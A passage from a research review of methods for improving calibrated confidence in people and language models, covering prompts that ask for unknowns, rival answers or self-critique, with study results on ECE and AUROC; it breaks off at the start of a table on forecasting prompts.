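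The researchers sorted the topics using answers from people who later considered the alternative, then measured the effect on people who later listed unknowns. This was a sensible precaution because the topics that look worst in one set of answers do so partly by bad luck, and would tend to look better in the next set even without any intervention.

| Overconfidence (points) | No list | With unknowns | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
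|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident topics | 15.3 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 3.2 to 13.9 |
| Other topics | −2.6 | −3.9 | 1.3 | −4.0 to 6.2 |

This pattern is the basis for the claim that listing unknowns lowers confidence only where it is too high, but the evidence for it is weak. The effect was significant on one kind of topic and not on the other, which does not establish that the two effects differ. The direct test of the 7.2-point difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .063). Both intervals also include a fall of 5 points, so people may simply have hedged equally on every topic. The results best fit a prompt that lowers confidence selectively, but they don't rule out one that lowers it everywhere.

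The figures also measure overconfidence, so changes in accuracy contribute to them, though Walters and colleagues describe the 8.5 points as a reduction in confidence. On average, each person answered only four or five questions per block on the overconfident topics, so part of the fall could have occurred because the second block happened to have easier questions. Average accuracy over all nine topics was stable, but it could still have risen on some topics and fallen on others.

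Even if the selectivity is real, it is only between topics, and people could show it just by knowing that atomic weights are hard. Detecting an improvement within a topic would require comparing how far confidence fell on right answers and on wrong ones. Walters and colleagues do not report this comparison, so Study 3 leaves discrimination untested. They published a data file with the paper, which may allow someone else to check.

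One of the sample answers suggests that listing unknowns could lower confidence even when they are irrelevant. Asked whether a cup of drained canned green beans has fewer calories than three ounces of roasted chicken breast, someone listed the size of the can and whether it contained added salt. The question already specified one cup, and salt has no calories, so neither fact would have helped. Walters and colleagues did not report whether relevant unknowns lowered confidence more than irrelevant ones.

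### Retrievable and unretrievable unknowns

A prompt can only bring up gaps that a person is able to recognise. Walters and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Iraq had nuclear weapons before the 2003 invasion. An analyst who asks herself whether Iraq has enriched uranium, and realises she doesn't know, has a *known unknown*. If another analyst knows that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium but doesn't think of it when judging the probability, the uranium is a *retrievable unknown*, because a prompt could bring it to mind. For someone who has never heard that uranium matters, it is an *unretrievable unknown*, which they could learn from a teacher but not recall when asked what information is missing.

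They therefore expect the prompt to help only people who know enough about a subject to see what is missing. This is plausible but untested, because they did not measure expertise. If they are right, the prompt would not help complete novices, who may have the most to be unsure about but be able to name the fewest gaps.

Novices can still say that they know nothing about nuclear weapons. Walters and colleagues distinguish such general unknowns from specific ones. Before a football game, a specific unknown might be whether an injured quarterback will play, and a general one how well the two teams match up. The researchers don't know which kind affects confidence and calibration more.

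Naming a specific gap could improve discrimination between right and wrong answers because the gap can vary from question to question, whereas "I don't know much about this" applies equally to every question on a topic. Specific gaps also take more knowledge to find, so it matters whether language models can retrieve the relevant ones.

### Replications and later work

FORRT's *Management Science*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists eight studies from the journal that published the experiments on unknowns, but not those experiments. Someone may have tried to replicate them without the atlas recording it, but Product on Purpose also found no independent replication. The evidence for the exact prompt therefore comes from two experiments by one team, both using general-knowledge questions. The team suggested asking for unknowns and alternatives together, but did not test this.

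Hu and Simmons (2022) list this method among those that have reduced overconfidence. In their own ten studies, they drew attention to other possibilities in a different way, by asking people how likely every outcome was. This usually made people more overconfident.

Asking people to explain in detail how something works is more similar to the unknowns prompt, and it makes them notice gaps in their understanding. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* explicitly makes the comparison with known unknowns. But noticing these gaps doesn't always change what people think. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2023), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people's political views stayed as extreme as before. Political views aren't answers to factual questions, so this is only indirect evidence about confidence.

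Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) challenge the theory more seriously in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*. They argue that people are often well aware of their ignorance but don't know how to turn it into a number. In one experiment, 480 people saw five ranges for a quantity such as commuting time in Atlanta. They picked the range they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen worker would fall in it. Their average estimate was 41%, and the true average was 28%. Half of them were also asked to rate how confident they were that they had picked the right range, but this made no difference to their estimates.

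People who felt less sure of their range did give lower probabilities, and those who were "not at all confident" were well calibrated. But people who felt very sure gave higher probabilities than a separate group gave for the share of workers in the most common range, whichever it was. Those probabilities were too high, because even someone certain of their range should give only the share of workers in it, and any doubt should lower the figure. Soll and colleagues think people average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, which has four experiments.

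If they are right, people who bring an unknown to mind may still adjust their confidence by the wrong amount. But a rating, unlike a list, doesn't require anyone to name a particular missing fact, so the experiment doesn't show that asking people to list unknowns would fail on the same questions.

Walters and colleagues also hoped that their prompt would help people who give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate quantities, such as the cost of an advertising campaign. Asking these people for "the alternative" makes little sense, but asking them what information is missing does. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2022), which asked people to reconsider their first estimates by imagining bets on them or arguing for other values.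 Neither method helped much. Automatically stretching the ranges and then asking people for new estimates worked better.

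## Models asked for facts or rival answers before giving confidence

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to apply "consider the opposite" to language models. They took the idea from experiments by Lord, Lepper and Preston and by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, and asked models to list rival answers rather than what they did not know.

### Several guesses, each with a probability

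With this prompt, the model gives its *k* best guesses and the probability that each is correct. The guess with the highest probability counts as the answer, and its probability as the model's confidence. The model doesn't have to find flaws in its top guess. The closest human counterpart is the experiment in which Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein showed people a second possible answer.

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia questions, science exam questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered ECE for every model on the science and misconception questions. On the trivia questions, the models were already well calibrated and the extra guesses made little difference, though GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.041.

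| GPT-4 on science questions | ECE | ECE after scaling | Brier score after scaling | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.843 |
| Two guesses | 0.140 | 0.048 | 0.185 | 0.813 |
| Four guesses | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.185 | 0.815 |

"Scaling" here means temperature scaling, which recalibrates all the confidence figures with one fitted number. It cut the ECE of the single guess from 0.201 to 0.084, most of the reduction achieved with four guesses. After scaling, the Brier score was worse with four guesses than with one.

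The last column averages the model's accuracy as it answers more of the questions, starting with those it is most confident about. Higher is better, but the score rewards accuracy as well as discrimination, so it isn't a substitute for AUROC. Asking for four guesses raised the score in five of the 15 combinations of model and question set, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in one. The extra guesses reliably reduced overconfidence, but they didn't reliably help to pick out errors. Asking for four guesses may also have hinted that the first could be wrong.

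A later paper, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, reported AUROC. It compared asking for one guess with asking for two on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models, using multiple-choice and open questions. With two guesses, ECE fell in all eight comparisons, but AUROC rose in four and fell in four. GPT-4.1 had the largest AUROC gain, from 0.648 to 0.734 on multiple-choice questions, while DeepSeek-V3's AUROC fell from 0.712 to 0.671 on open ones.

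On contest mathematics, the pattern is closer to pure hedging. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems from four competitions. When the model gave several guesses instead of one, its average ECE fell from 40.2 to 32.1 points, but its AUROC hardly moved, from 0.837 to 0.843. The lower ECE came with a drop in accuracy from 51.5% to 44.9%.

These ECE figures may be too high. On one competition the model got 67.4% right when it gave a single guess, so overconfidence alone could raise its ECE to at most 32.6, but the reported value is 40.8. Li and colleagues calculated ECE on repeated subsamples of the answers, which probably contained a larger share of wrong ones. That would inflate overconfidence without affecting AUROC.

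### Facts first, then an answer

In Fact-and-Reflection prompting, the model lists the facts it needs to answer the question, gives their sources, reasons from them, and then answers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, based the method on research about anchoring. They expected a model that collects several facts before reasoning to be less likely to fix on the first one.

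One paper tested GPT-3 on 229 yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and 100 factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 30.3 points with a plain prompt to 22.8 with the paper's method. The abstract reports a 23.5% reduction, but these two figures give nearly 25%. Accuracy also rose from 60.3% to 64.0%, so better answers may explain part of the improvement in calibration.

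The published ECE averages two internal measures of confidence, the probability of the words in the answer and the probability of "True" when the model judges whether its answer is true. The result therefore doesn't cover verbalized confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's stated figures had the worst calibration of the three kinds of confidence they tried, and left them out of the main comparison.

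They gave no AUROC either, but their second measure, MacroCE, can detect a shift that differs between right and wrong answers. It averages two errors: how far mean confidence on right answers falls below 100%, and how far mean confidence on wrong answers rises above zero. A uniform shift makes one error larger and the other smaller by the same amount, so MacroCE stays the same. MacroCE fell from 54.6 to 47.0, which suggests that confidence separated right from wrong answers better. However, the paper reports a MacroCE of 106.3 for verbalized confidence, and an average of these two errors can't exceed 100, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated it.

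Some answers also included a concern, such as a remark that there was not yet enough evidence. The table compares Fact-and-Reflection with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to think step by step.

| | Answers with a concern | Accuracy with a concern | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 3.9% | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 8.8% | 25.0% | 67.0% |

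These figures imply that concerns under Fact-and-Reflection accompanied about 18% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. Treating a concern as low confidence and its absence as high confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.57, compared with 0.51 for chain-of-thought. Concerns therefore help distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but most wrong answers came without one.

The scoring may exaggerate even this result. An answer counted as right only if it matched the expected one exactly, so a reply that the evidence was insufficient would count as wrong whatever the model knew. The sample is also small, at 29 questions (8.8% of 329). A follow-up provides better evidence. When Zhao and colleagues supplied outside knowledge, accuracy improved by 68% on the questions with concerns and by 15% on a random selection of the same size. The concerns apparently marked questions on which the model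 lacked facts, though accuracy also has more room to improve when most answers are wrong.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, later tested the prompt with verbalized confidence on four models, using academic, trivia and mathematics questions.

| Average over four models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 70.0% | 0.221 | 0.683 |
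| Chain-of-thought | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |

Discrimination improved on average, but telling the models to think step by step did better on every measure. Listing facts may therefore have helped mainly by making the models reason before answering. The gains in ECE came entirely from the two models that started very overconfident, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3-27B. On o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which already reason before they answer, Fact-and-Reflection made ECE slightly worse.

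*MetaFaith* (2025) found another drawback in tests on four models. With the prompt, how cautious or confident the models sounded matched their internal confidence less closely. A model may therefore express more doubt without having become less sure.

### Dividing confidence by the total for all rivals

Rival answers can also expose confidence that makes no sense. If a model is 60% sure that an actor was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% sure that it was 1990, at least one figure is too high. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, turned this into a correction, which they call DINCO. It works as follows:

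1. The model answers the question.
2. It produces several rival answers, or distractors. A search through its most probable answers can supply them, or a prompt can ask for a list.
3. In a separate prompt for each answer, the model gives its confidence that the answer is correct.
4. A small second model compares the answers and gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer.
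5. The main answer's confidence is divided by the total for all the answers, unless the total is below 100%.

If $c_0$ is the confidence in the main answer, $c_j$ the confidence in rival $j$, and $w_j$ its weight from step 4, the corrected confidence is

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\bigr)} .$$

Suppose a model answers 1980 with 90% confidence and gives three other years 70%, 60% and 30%. The four years contradict one another, so each has a weight of 1. Their confidences add up to 250%, so the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.9/2.5 = 36%. On another question, the model again gives its answer 90%, but gives the three rivals 5%, 3% and 2%. These add up to 100%, so the confidence in its answer stays at 90%. Recalibration would have given both answers the same corrected confidence, because it wouldn't have used the extra information from the rivals.

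The full method then averages this result with self-consistency, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. If three of six attempts gave 1980, the final confidence would be (36% + 50%)/2 = 43%.

In practice, a model's confidence in rival answers can add up to far more than 100%. When asked how long a certain scholar served as Mufti of Tunisia, GPT-4.1 answered two years with 100% confidence, but the correct answer was three. It then gave either 80% or 100% confidence to every other whole number of years from one to ten. Dividing its confidence in the original answer by the total for all ten reduced it to 10%.

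Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute such totals to *suggestibility*: when a model has little information about a claim, putting the claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it. They assume that this inflates confidence in all the answers to a question by roughly the same factor. If the uninflated figures add up to 100%, the total gives that factor, and dividing each figure by it removes the inflation. Each answer needs its own prompt because a model given all the rivals together can use arithmetic to make its figures add up to 100%, which hides the inflation.

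Totals were higher on questions the model got wrong, both for a small model on trivia and for GPT-4.1 on harder factual questions, which supports using the total as a sign that an answer may be wrong. This is weaker evidence for their explanation, since a model might also accept several answers because it rates each one as plausible, whether or not a prompt mentions them. The correction doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

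Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt divided people's ratings in the same way. As in their experiment, the division itself can lower confidence, so AUROC matters more here than the fall in ECE. The table lists ECE, then AUROC, for numerical verbalized confidence on 1,000 trivia questions.

| Model | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Division only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.232 / 0.870 | 0.117 / 0.857 |
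| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364 / 0.697 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.069 / 0.812 | 0.170 / 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.226 / 0.773 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.183 / 0.825 | 0.037 / 0.857 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.311 / 0.731 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.267 / 0.787 | 0.101 / 0.791 |

Division alone improved both scores on all four models, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.12. Asking for ten guesses with probabilities in a single prompt lowered AUROC on three of the four. Separate ratings seem to contain information that is missing from a joint list.

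The rival answers in these tests came from searching the models' internal probabilities, which users of commercial models often can't do. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried a version that uses only text. On hard factual questions, it gave GPT-4.1 a better ECE than self-consistency (0.161 against 0.220) but a much worse AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). The full method reached an AUROC of 0.786. The strongest evidence for better discrimination therefore comes from a method that needs access to internal probabilities as well as a prompt.

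*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) independently tested the method on four small models, using a mix of mathematics, science and general questions. The full method clearly raised AUROC on three models, for example from 0.510 to 0.762 on Llama 3.2-3B. On Gemma 2-2B, AUROC barely changed and ECE rose from 0.256 to 0.408. Accuracy fell by at least ten points on every model, so the AUROC figures before and after were computed on different sets of answers.

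A variant of division without self-consistency avoids that problem, because it left accuracy almost unchanged. On Llama 3.1-8B, recalibration by temperature scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.225 to 0.080 but left AUROC at 0.68. The variant had a higher ECE, 0.120, but raised AUROC to 0.718. Part of that gain may come from using the model's internal probability of "True" instead of a stated number. On Qwen 2.5-3B, the variant did not improve ECE.

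### Rival answers and missing facts

The probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 100%, so giving probability to a rival limits how much the original answer can have. If 1982 has a 30% chance of being right, 1980 can have at most 70%. Listing a missing fact doesn't set a limit like this. A model that writes "I don't know when this actor made his first film" could reasonably lower its confidence in 1980 by two points or by forty. Missing facts also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so there is no sum to check for inconsistency. In the weighted average that represents the theory of Walters and colleagues, the list of missing facts doesn't determine the weight $w$.

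A list of rival answers may not include the right one, so *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* adds "None of the above". The model lists every answer it considers possible and assigns probabilities that must add up to 100%, with "None of the above" taking whatever is left. This lets the model express doubt even when it can't name a rival. The method improved both ECE and AUROC over a single stated confidence in all eight comparisons, with little change in accuracy. On open questions, GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.100 and its AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.718. Without "None of the above", its AUROC was only 0.688.

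Having the model weigh the options together also mattered. In one variant, GPT-4.1 could give probabilities that didn't add up to 1, and the researchers then divided each one by the total. On multiple-choice questions, where the list of rivals is complete, this raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750. On open questions, it lowered AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674. ECE improved on both kinds of question, from 0.175 to 0.125 on the open ones, so ECE alone would not have shown the drop in AUROC.

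On olympiad mathematics, asking Qwen3-4B for a full distribution made its results worse. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305, and AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. The researchers' explanation is that a solution leads step by step to one result, so the model has few plausible alternatives to name. Doubt about such an answer is more likely to concern a particular step, and a model can look for a doubtful step only once it has a solution to criticise.

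## Models asked to criticise their own answers

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether having a model check its own solution for mistakes improves its verbalized confidence. In their Self-Critique prompt, they give the model a question and its earlier response and instruct it to reassess both, considering ambiguities, logical steps and anything it overlooked. The model then answers again and states a new confidence.

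Unlike a listing prompt, this prompt doesn't require the model to name a specific flaw. The model is also free to change its answer. Both this prompt and the plain prompt include the instruction to give a lower figure if unsure, so that instruction can't explain a difference between them.

### Five rounds of self-critique

Zong and colleagues ran five rounds of self-criticism with four open models: Llama, Qwen, and a version of each that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. They gave the model all its earlier responses in every round. Average ECE rose and AUROC fell on factual questions, while both measures improved slightly on mathematics.

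The table gives results for verbalized confidence before and after self-critique. ComparisonQA has multiple-choice questions about single facts. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" MATH-Perturb has altered versions of competition math problems.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ComparisonQA | 69.7% → 68.4% | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
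| Qwen-2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 65.1% → 62.9% | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 37.4% | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.3% | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrategyQA | 58.5% → 57.6% | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 65.1% | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

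Most of these changes are small. The StrategyQA percentages are consistent with a test of 229 questions, which would mean Qwen answered only five fewer correctly, and a change of 0.009 in AUROC could easily be due to chance. The largest change is in Qwen's ECE on ComparisonQA. If Qwen was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence there rose from about 89% to 92%. On StrategyQA its mean confidence barely changed, and ECE rose because its accuracy fell.

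The last row is strange because the model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. With 65% of the answers right, overconfidence alone could raise ECE to at most 0.35. The reported ECE is higher, so either the model stated low confidence in many right answers or the researchers' software misread its confidence figures. Either way, we can learn little about self-critique from this row.

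Over the five rounds, Llama grew steadily less confident and Qwen grew more confident, while the two reasoning models changed little. Zong and colleagues conclude that repeated critique amplifies each model's existing tendency. If they are right, the direction of the shift depends on the model rather than on whether its answer is wrong, and Llama's falling confidence would then be close to hedging. Someone who tested only Llama on hard questions could easily conclude that self-critique cures overconfidence.

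Two models are limited evidence for this, though. They could see their earlier confidence figures, so they may simply have continued a trend from the first rounds. Zong and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the models answered again without being told to reassess anything, and they did not report the shifts separately for right and wrong answers. However, the fall in average AUROC on factual questions suggests that critique did not pick out the errors.

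### Critiques written with the correct answer in view

Zong and colleagues got better results by training models on critiques from GPT-4o. They had a smaller model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence in each answer. They then gave GPT-4o each response, the correct answer, and a reference solution or list of relevant facts, and GPT-4o explained whether the confidence was too high, too low or about right. In one example, the smaller model had wrongly answered "no" with some doubt, and GPT-4o suggested a confidence of around 20%. The smaller model learned to produce these critiques, but it had no access to correct answers during testing.

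On StrategyQA, training lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.226 to 0.179 and raised its AUROC from 0.612 to 0.644. The reasoning model's ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.176, and its AUROC rose from 0.559 to 0.630. Accuracy also rose, by 3.9 points for Qwen and 8.3 for the reasoning model, which could account for most of the fall in ECE. The gains in AUROC are better evidence that confidence became more informative, although the answers also changed after training.

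The critiques account for only part of the improvement. Zong and colleagues also trained Qwen simply to state 80% confidence in answers it had got right and 20% in those it had got wrong. This lowered its ECE to 0.193 and raised its AUROC to 0.629, more than half of the improvement from training on critiques. Both kinds of training use information about which answers were right, which a model criticising itself does not have.

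Training made almost no difference on ComparisonQA. Zong and colleagues think a critic has more to examine when a question needs several steps of reasoning. Their Qwen model trained on StrategyQA critiques was also somewhat better calibrated than the untrained model on MATH-Perturb, a kind of question it hadn't trained on (ECE of 0.571 versus 0.609).

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Self-critique may also suffer because models favour answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) call this "ownership bias" in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and put each of the four options into the conversation in turn, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Each time, they asked the model how confident it was that the answer was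 correct. Because they tested all four options, the model was often rating an answer it would not have chosen.

The table gives the results when models stated their confidence as a percentage.

| Model | Extra confidence when the answer appears as its own (points) | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.1 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 1.5 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
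| Qwen3-4B | 19.5 | 0.654 | 0.461 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.4 | 0.676 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 12.1 | 0.713 | 0.592 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 32.1 | 0.677 | 0.362 |

The average difference was 18.1 points, and it grew to 26.8 when models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 11.2 points when it gave percentages. The open models also showed it on grade-school mathematics, common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options, with smaller average differences of between 8 and 17 points.

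As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the model's answer into a user message and asking how likely *the* answer, rather than *your* answer, is to be correct. This needs no training and works with any chat model.

It is less clear whether the remedy helps users find errors. Three of every four answers in the main test were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the scores. The average Brier score for confidence given as a percentage fell from 0.547 to 0.352, but subtracting 18 percentage points from every rating would have achieved most of that improvement. The researchers plotted right and wrong answers separately and generally saw no clear difference between them. However, the bias looked strongest for a cluster of wrong answers, which models rated near 0% when they were presented as a user's and up to 60% when they were presented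 as the model's own. If that cluster is large, the remedy also improves discrimination between right and wrong answers, but the researchers did not report AUROC, which would measure this.

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of a model seeing its own answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let them change their answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". They measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities, mainly in Gemma 3-12B.

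When Gemma's first answer was hidden and it received no new information, its confidence in that answer stayed almost exactly at the right level, but it ended up 21 points too high when the answer was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from another model, and Gemma then changed its answer about as often as when the answer was hidden. Gemma was not just copying what it saw, because on the trivial task of picking the even number out of two, it rejected a wrong answer shown as its own about three-quarters of the time.

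The same experiment found the opposite problem when criticism came from outside. When Gemma's own answer was hidden and it learned that another model with a stated accuracy disagreed, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as that accuracy justified. When the other model agreed, Gemma's confidence changed by roughly the right amount. It isn't clear which bias would be stronger when a model writes the objection itself.

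### Reasoning before answering

Critiquing an answer involves reasoning, and reasoning alone can raise a model's confidence. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts on more than 15,000 MMLU questions. They told the model either to reply with only the letter of its answer or to think through at least three steps first. They tested Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-11B, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2-9B, Yi-1.5-9B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

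All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Reasoning also improved accuracy, which partly hid the damage to calibration. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11 overall, but it rose from 0.07 to 0.09 on questions where the model chose the same answer with and without reasoning. The other six models' ECE also rose on such questions. The two Llama models had the largest increase, from 0.06 to 0.21.

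Fu and colleagues attribute this to how models generate text. A model predicts each word from everything before it, so after three steps of argument for option B, "B" becomes a very likely next letter whether or not the argument is sound. In one example, a model was asked which of four items is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. Its reasoning wrongly listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but it then correctly chose slow heartbeat as its answer. Its confidence was still about ten points higher than when it gave the same answer without reasoning.

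Confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones, the opposite of what a good critique should do. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since models were already surer of their right answers and their confidence had less room to rise. These results also measure internal probabilities, not verbalized confidence. Verbalized confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better when Fang, Zhao and colleagues told models to think step by step.

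*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also measured verbalized confidence, and its results are much more favourable to reasoning. It compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the published tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying mistake.

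Yoon and colleagues attribute better calibration to trying alternatives and backtracking. Calibration got worse when they removed these parts of the reasoning, whereas telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. This may explain why their results differ from Fu's. A model that takes three steps towards an answer mostly gives reasons for it, while one that considers an alternative along the way also gives some reasons against it. If so, criticism works better while the model is finding an answer than after it has one. People in the first experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff similarly wrote their reasons before choosing.

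### Self-critique by reasoning models

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-critique on three reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model first answered a question and gave its confidence. In a new session, it then received its earlier reasoning and rated the original answer again. It could not change the answer, so any difference came from confidence alone. There were three versions of the second prompt:

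1. A neutral one told the model to reason about its uncertainty, given the earlier reasoning and confidence.
2. A critical one told it to find flaws in them.
3. The last also told it to find flaws, but left out the earlier confidence.

The neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE across the models, and some confidence figures rose into the 85% to 100% range. Both critical prompts lowered average ECE, most of all on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that models often get wrong. On StrategyQA, where the models did better, the third prompt made ECE slightly worse. Lowering confidence on every answer would produce the same pattern, and Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results can't rule that out.

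The critique prompt made o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 less overconfident. Claude had been the best calibrated of the three, but it became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. Like the split between Llama and Qwen, this means that a critique prompt that helps one model can harm another.

Tests on newer models have not settled whether self-criticism improves calibration. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answer 99 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. In a second call, the models judged how likely the same answer was to be true. They were not asked to look for flaws, so the second call tested reassessment more than self-criticism.

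| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.048 → 0.075 | 0.049 → 0.061 | 0.937 → 0.959 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.029 → 0.133 | 0.042 → 0.132 | 0.956 → 0.920 |

Both models were well calibrated at first, so their calibration had little room to improve. DeepSeek's mean confidence fell to 77.6%, although 90.9% of its answers were right. Sonnet's AUROC rose, but this result is based on only eight errors and depended on the wording of the second question. With two equivalent versions of that question, AUROC was 0.927 and 0.909, both below its initial value.

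Reviewing an answer seems to help more when the model has new evidence to consider. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B reflect on each solution and then state their confidence, but did not isolate the effect of reflecting. They then showed each model part of a record of its past answers to similar questions, including its confidence in each answer and whether it was right. The model restated its confidence, and the researchers averaged the new figure with the model's success rate on the 50 most similar past cases.

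On a set of graduate-level questions, this method raised AUROC from 0.659 with ordinary verbalized confidence to 0.756 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 0.696 to 0.767 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knowing which questions are hard explains only part of the method's success. Across all their tests, when Zhang and colleagues compared only questions that were equally difficult for the other three models, AUROC was still 0.79, about 0.05 higher than for verbalized confidence.

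However, the record had to include grades from outside the model. Grades from a separate model, which matched the true grades 91% of the time, preserved most of the benefit. When each model graded its own past answers, the results were worse than with no grades, because it marked its confident mistakes as correct. A model criticising its answer from memory is likely to miss the same kind of mistake unless it can check something outside its own reasoning, as a coding agent can by inspecting the code.

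## Forecasting models asked about sources of uncertainty

A forecasting model can't inspect a future event the way a coding agent can inspect its code. Some relevant information is always missing, so a list of unknowns ought to be useful. Forecasts also allow a test that memorisation can't affect, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ended.

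### 38 prompts on 100 questions

Schoenegger and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting models, all of which resolved in December 2024. Some were about world events, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year, and others were about statistics, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than a week earlier.

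GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B answered each question under 38 prompts, which produced 14,781 usable forecasts. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction. The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their methods and planned analysis in advance.

One of the 37 prompts, "Explicit Uncertainty Sources", is the one that has the model list missing information, flawed reasoning and unexpected events. The table compares it with related prompts and with the two that clearly made forecasts worse. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement. The *p*-values come from the main analysis and are corrected for testing so many prompts.

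| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Adjusted *p* | Change, simple average | Mean distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | | | 13.4 |
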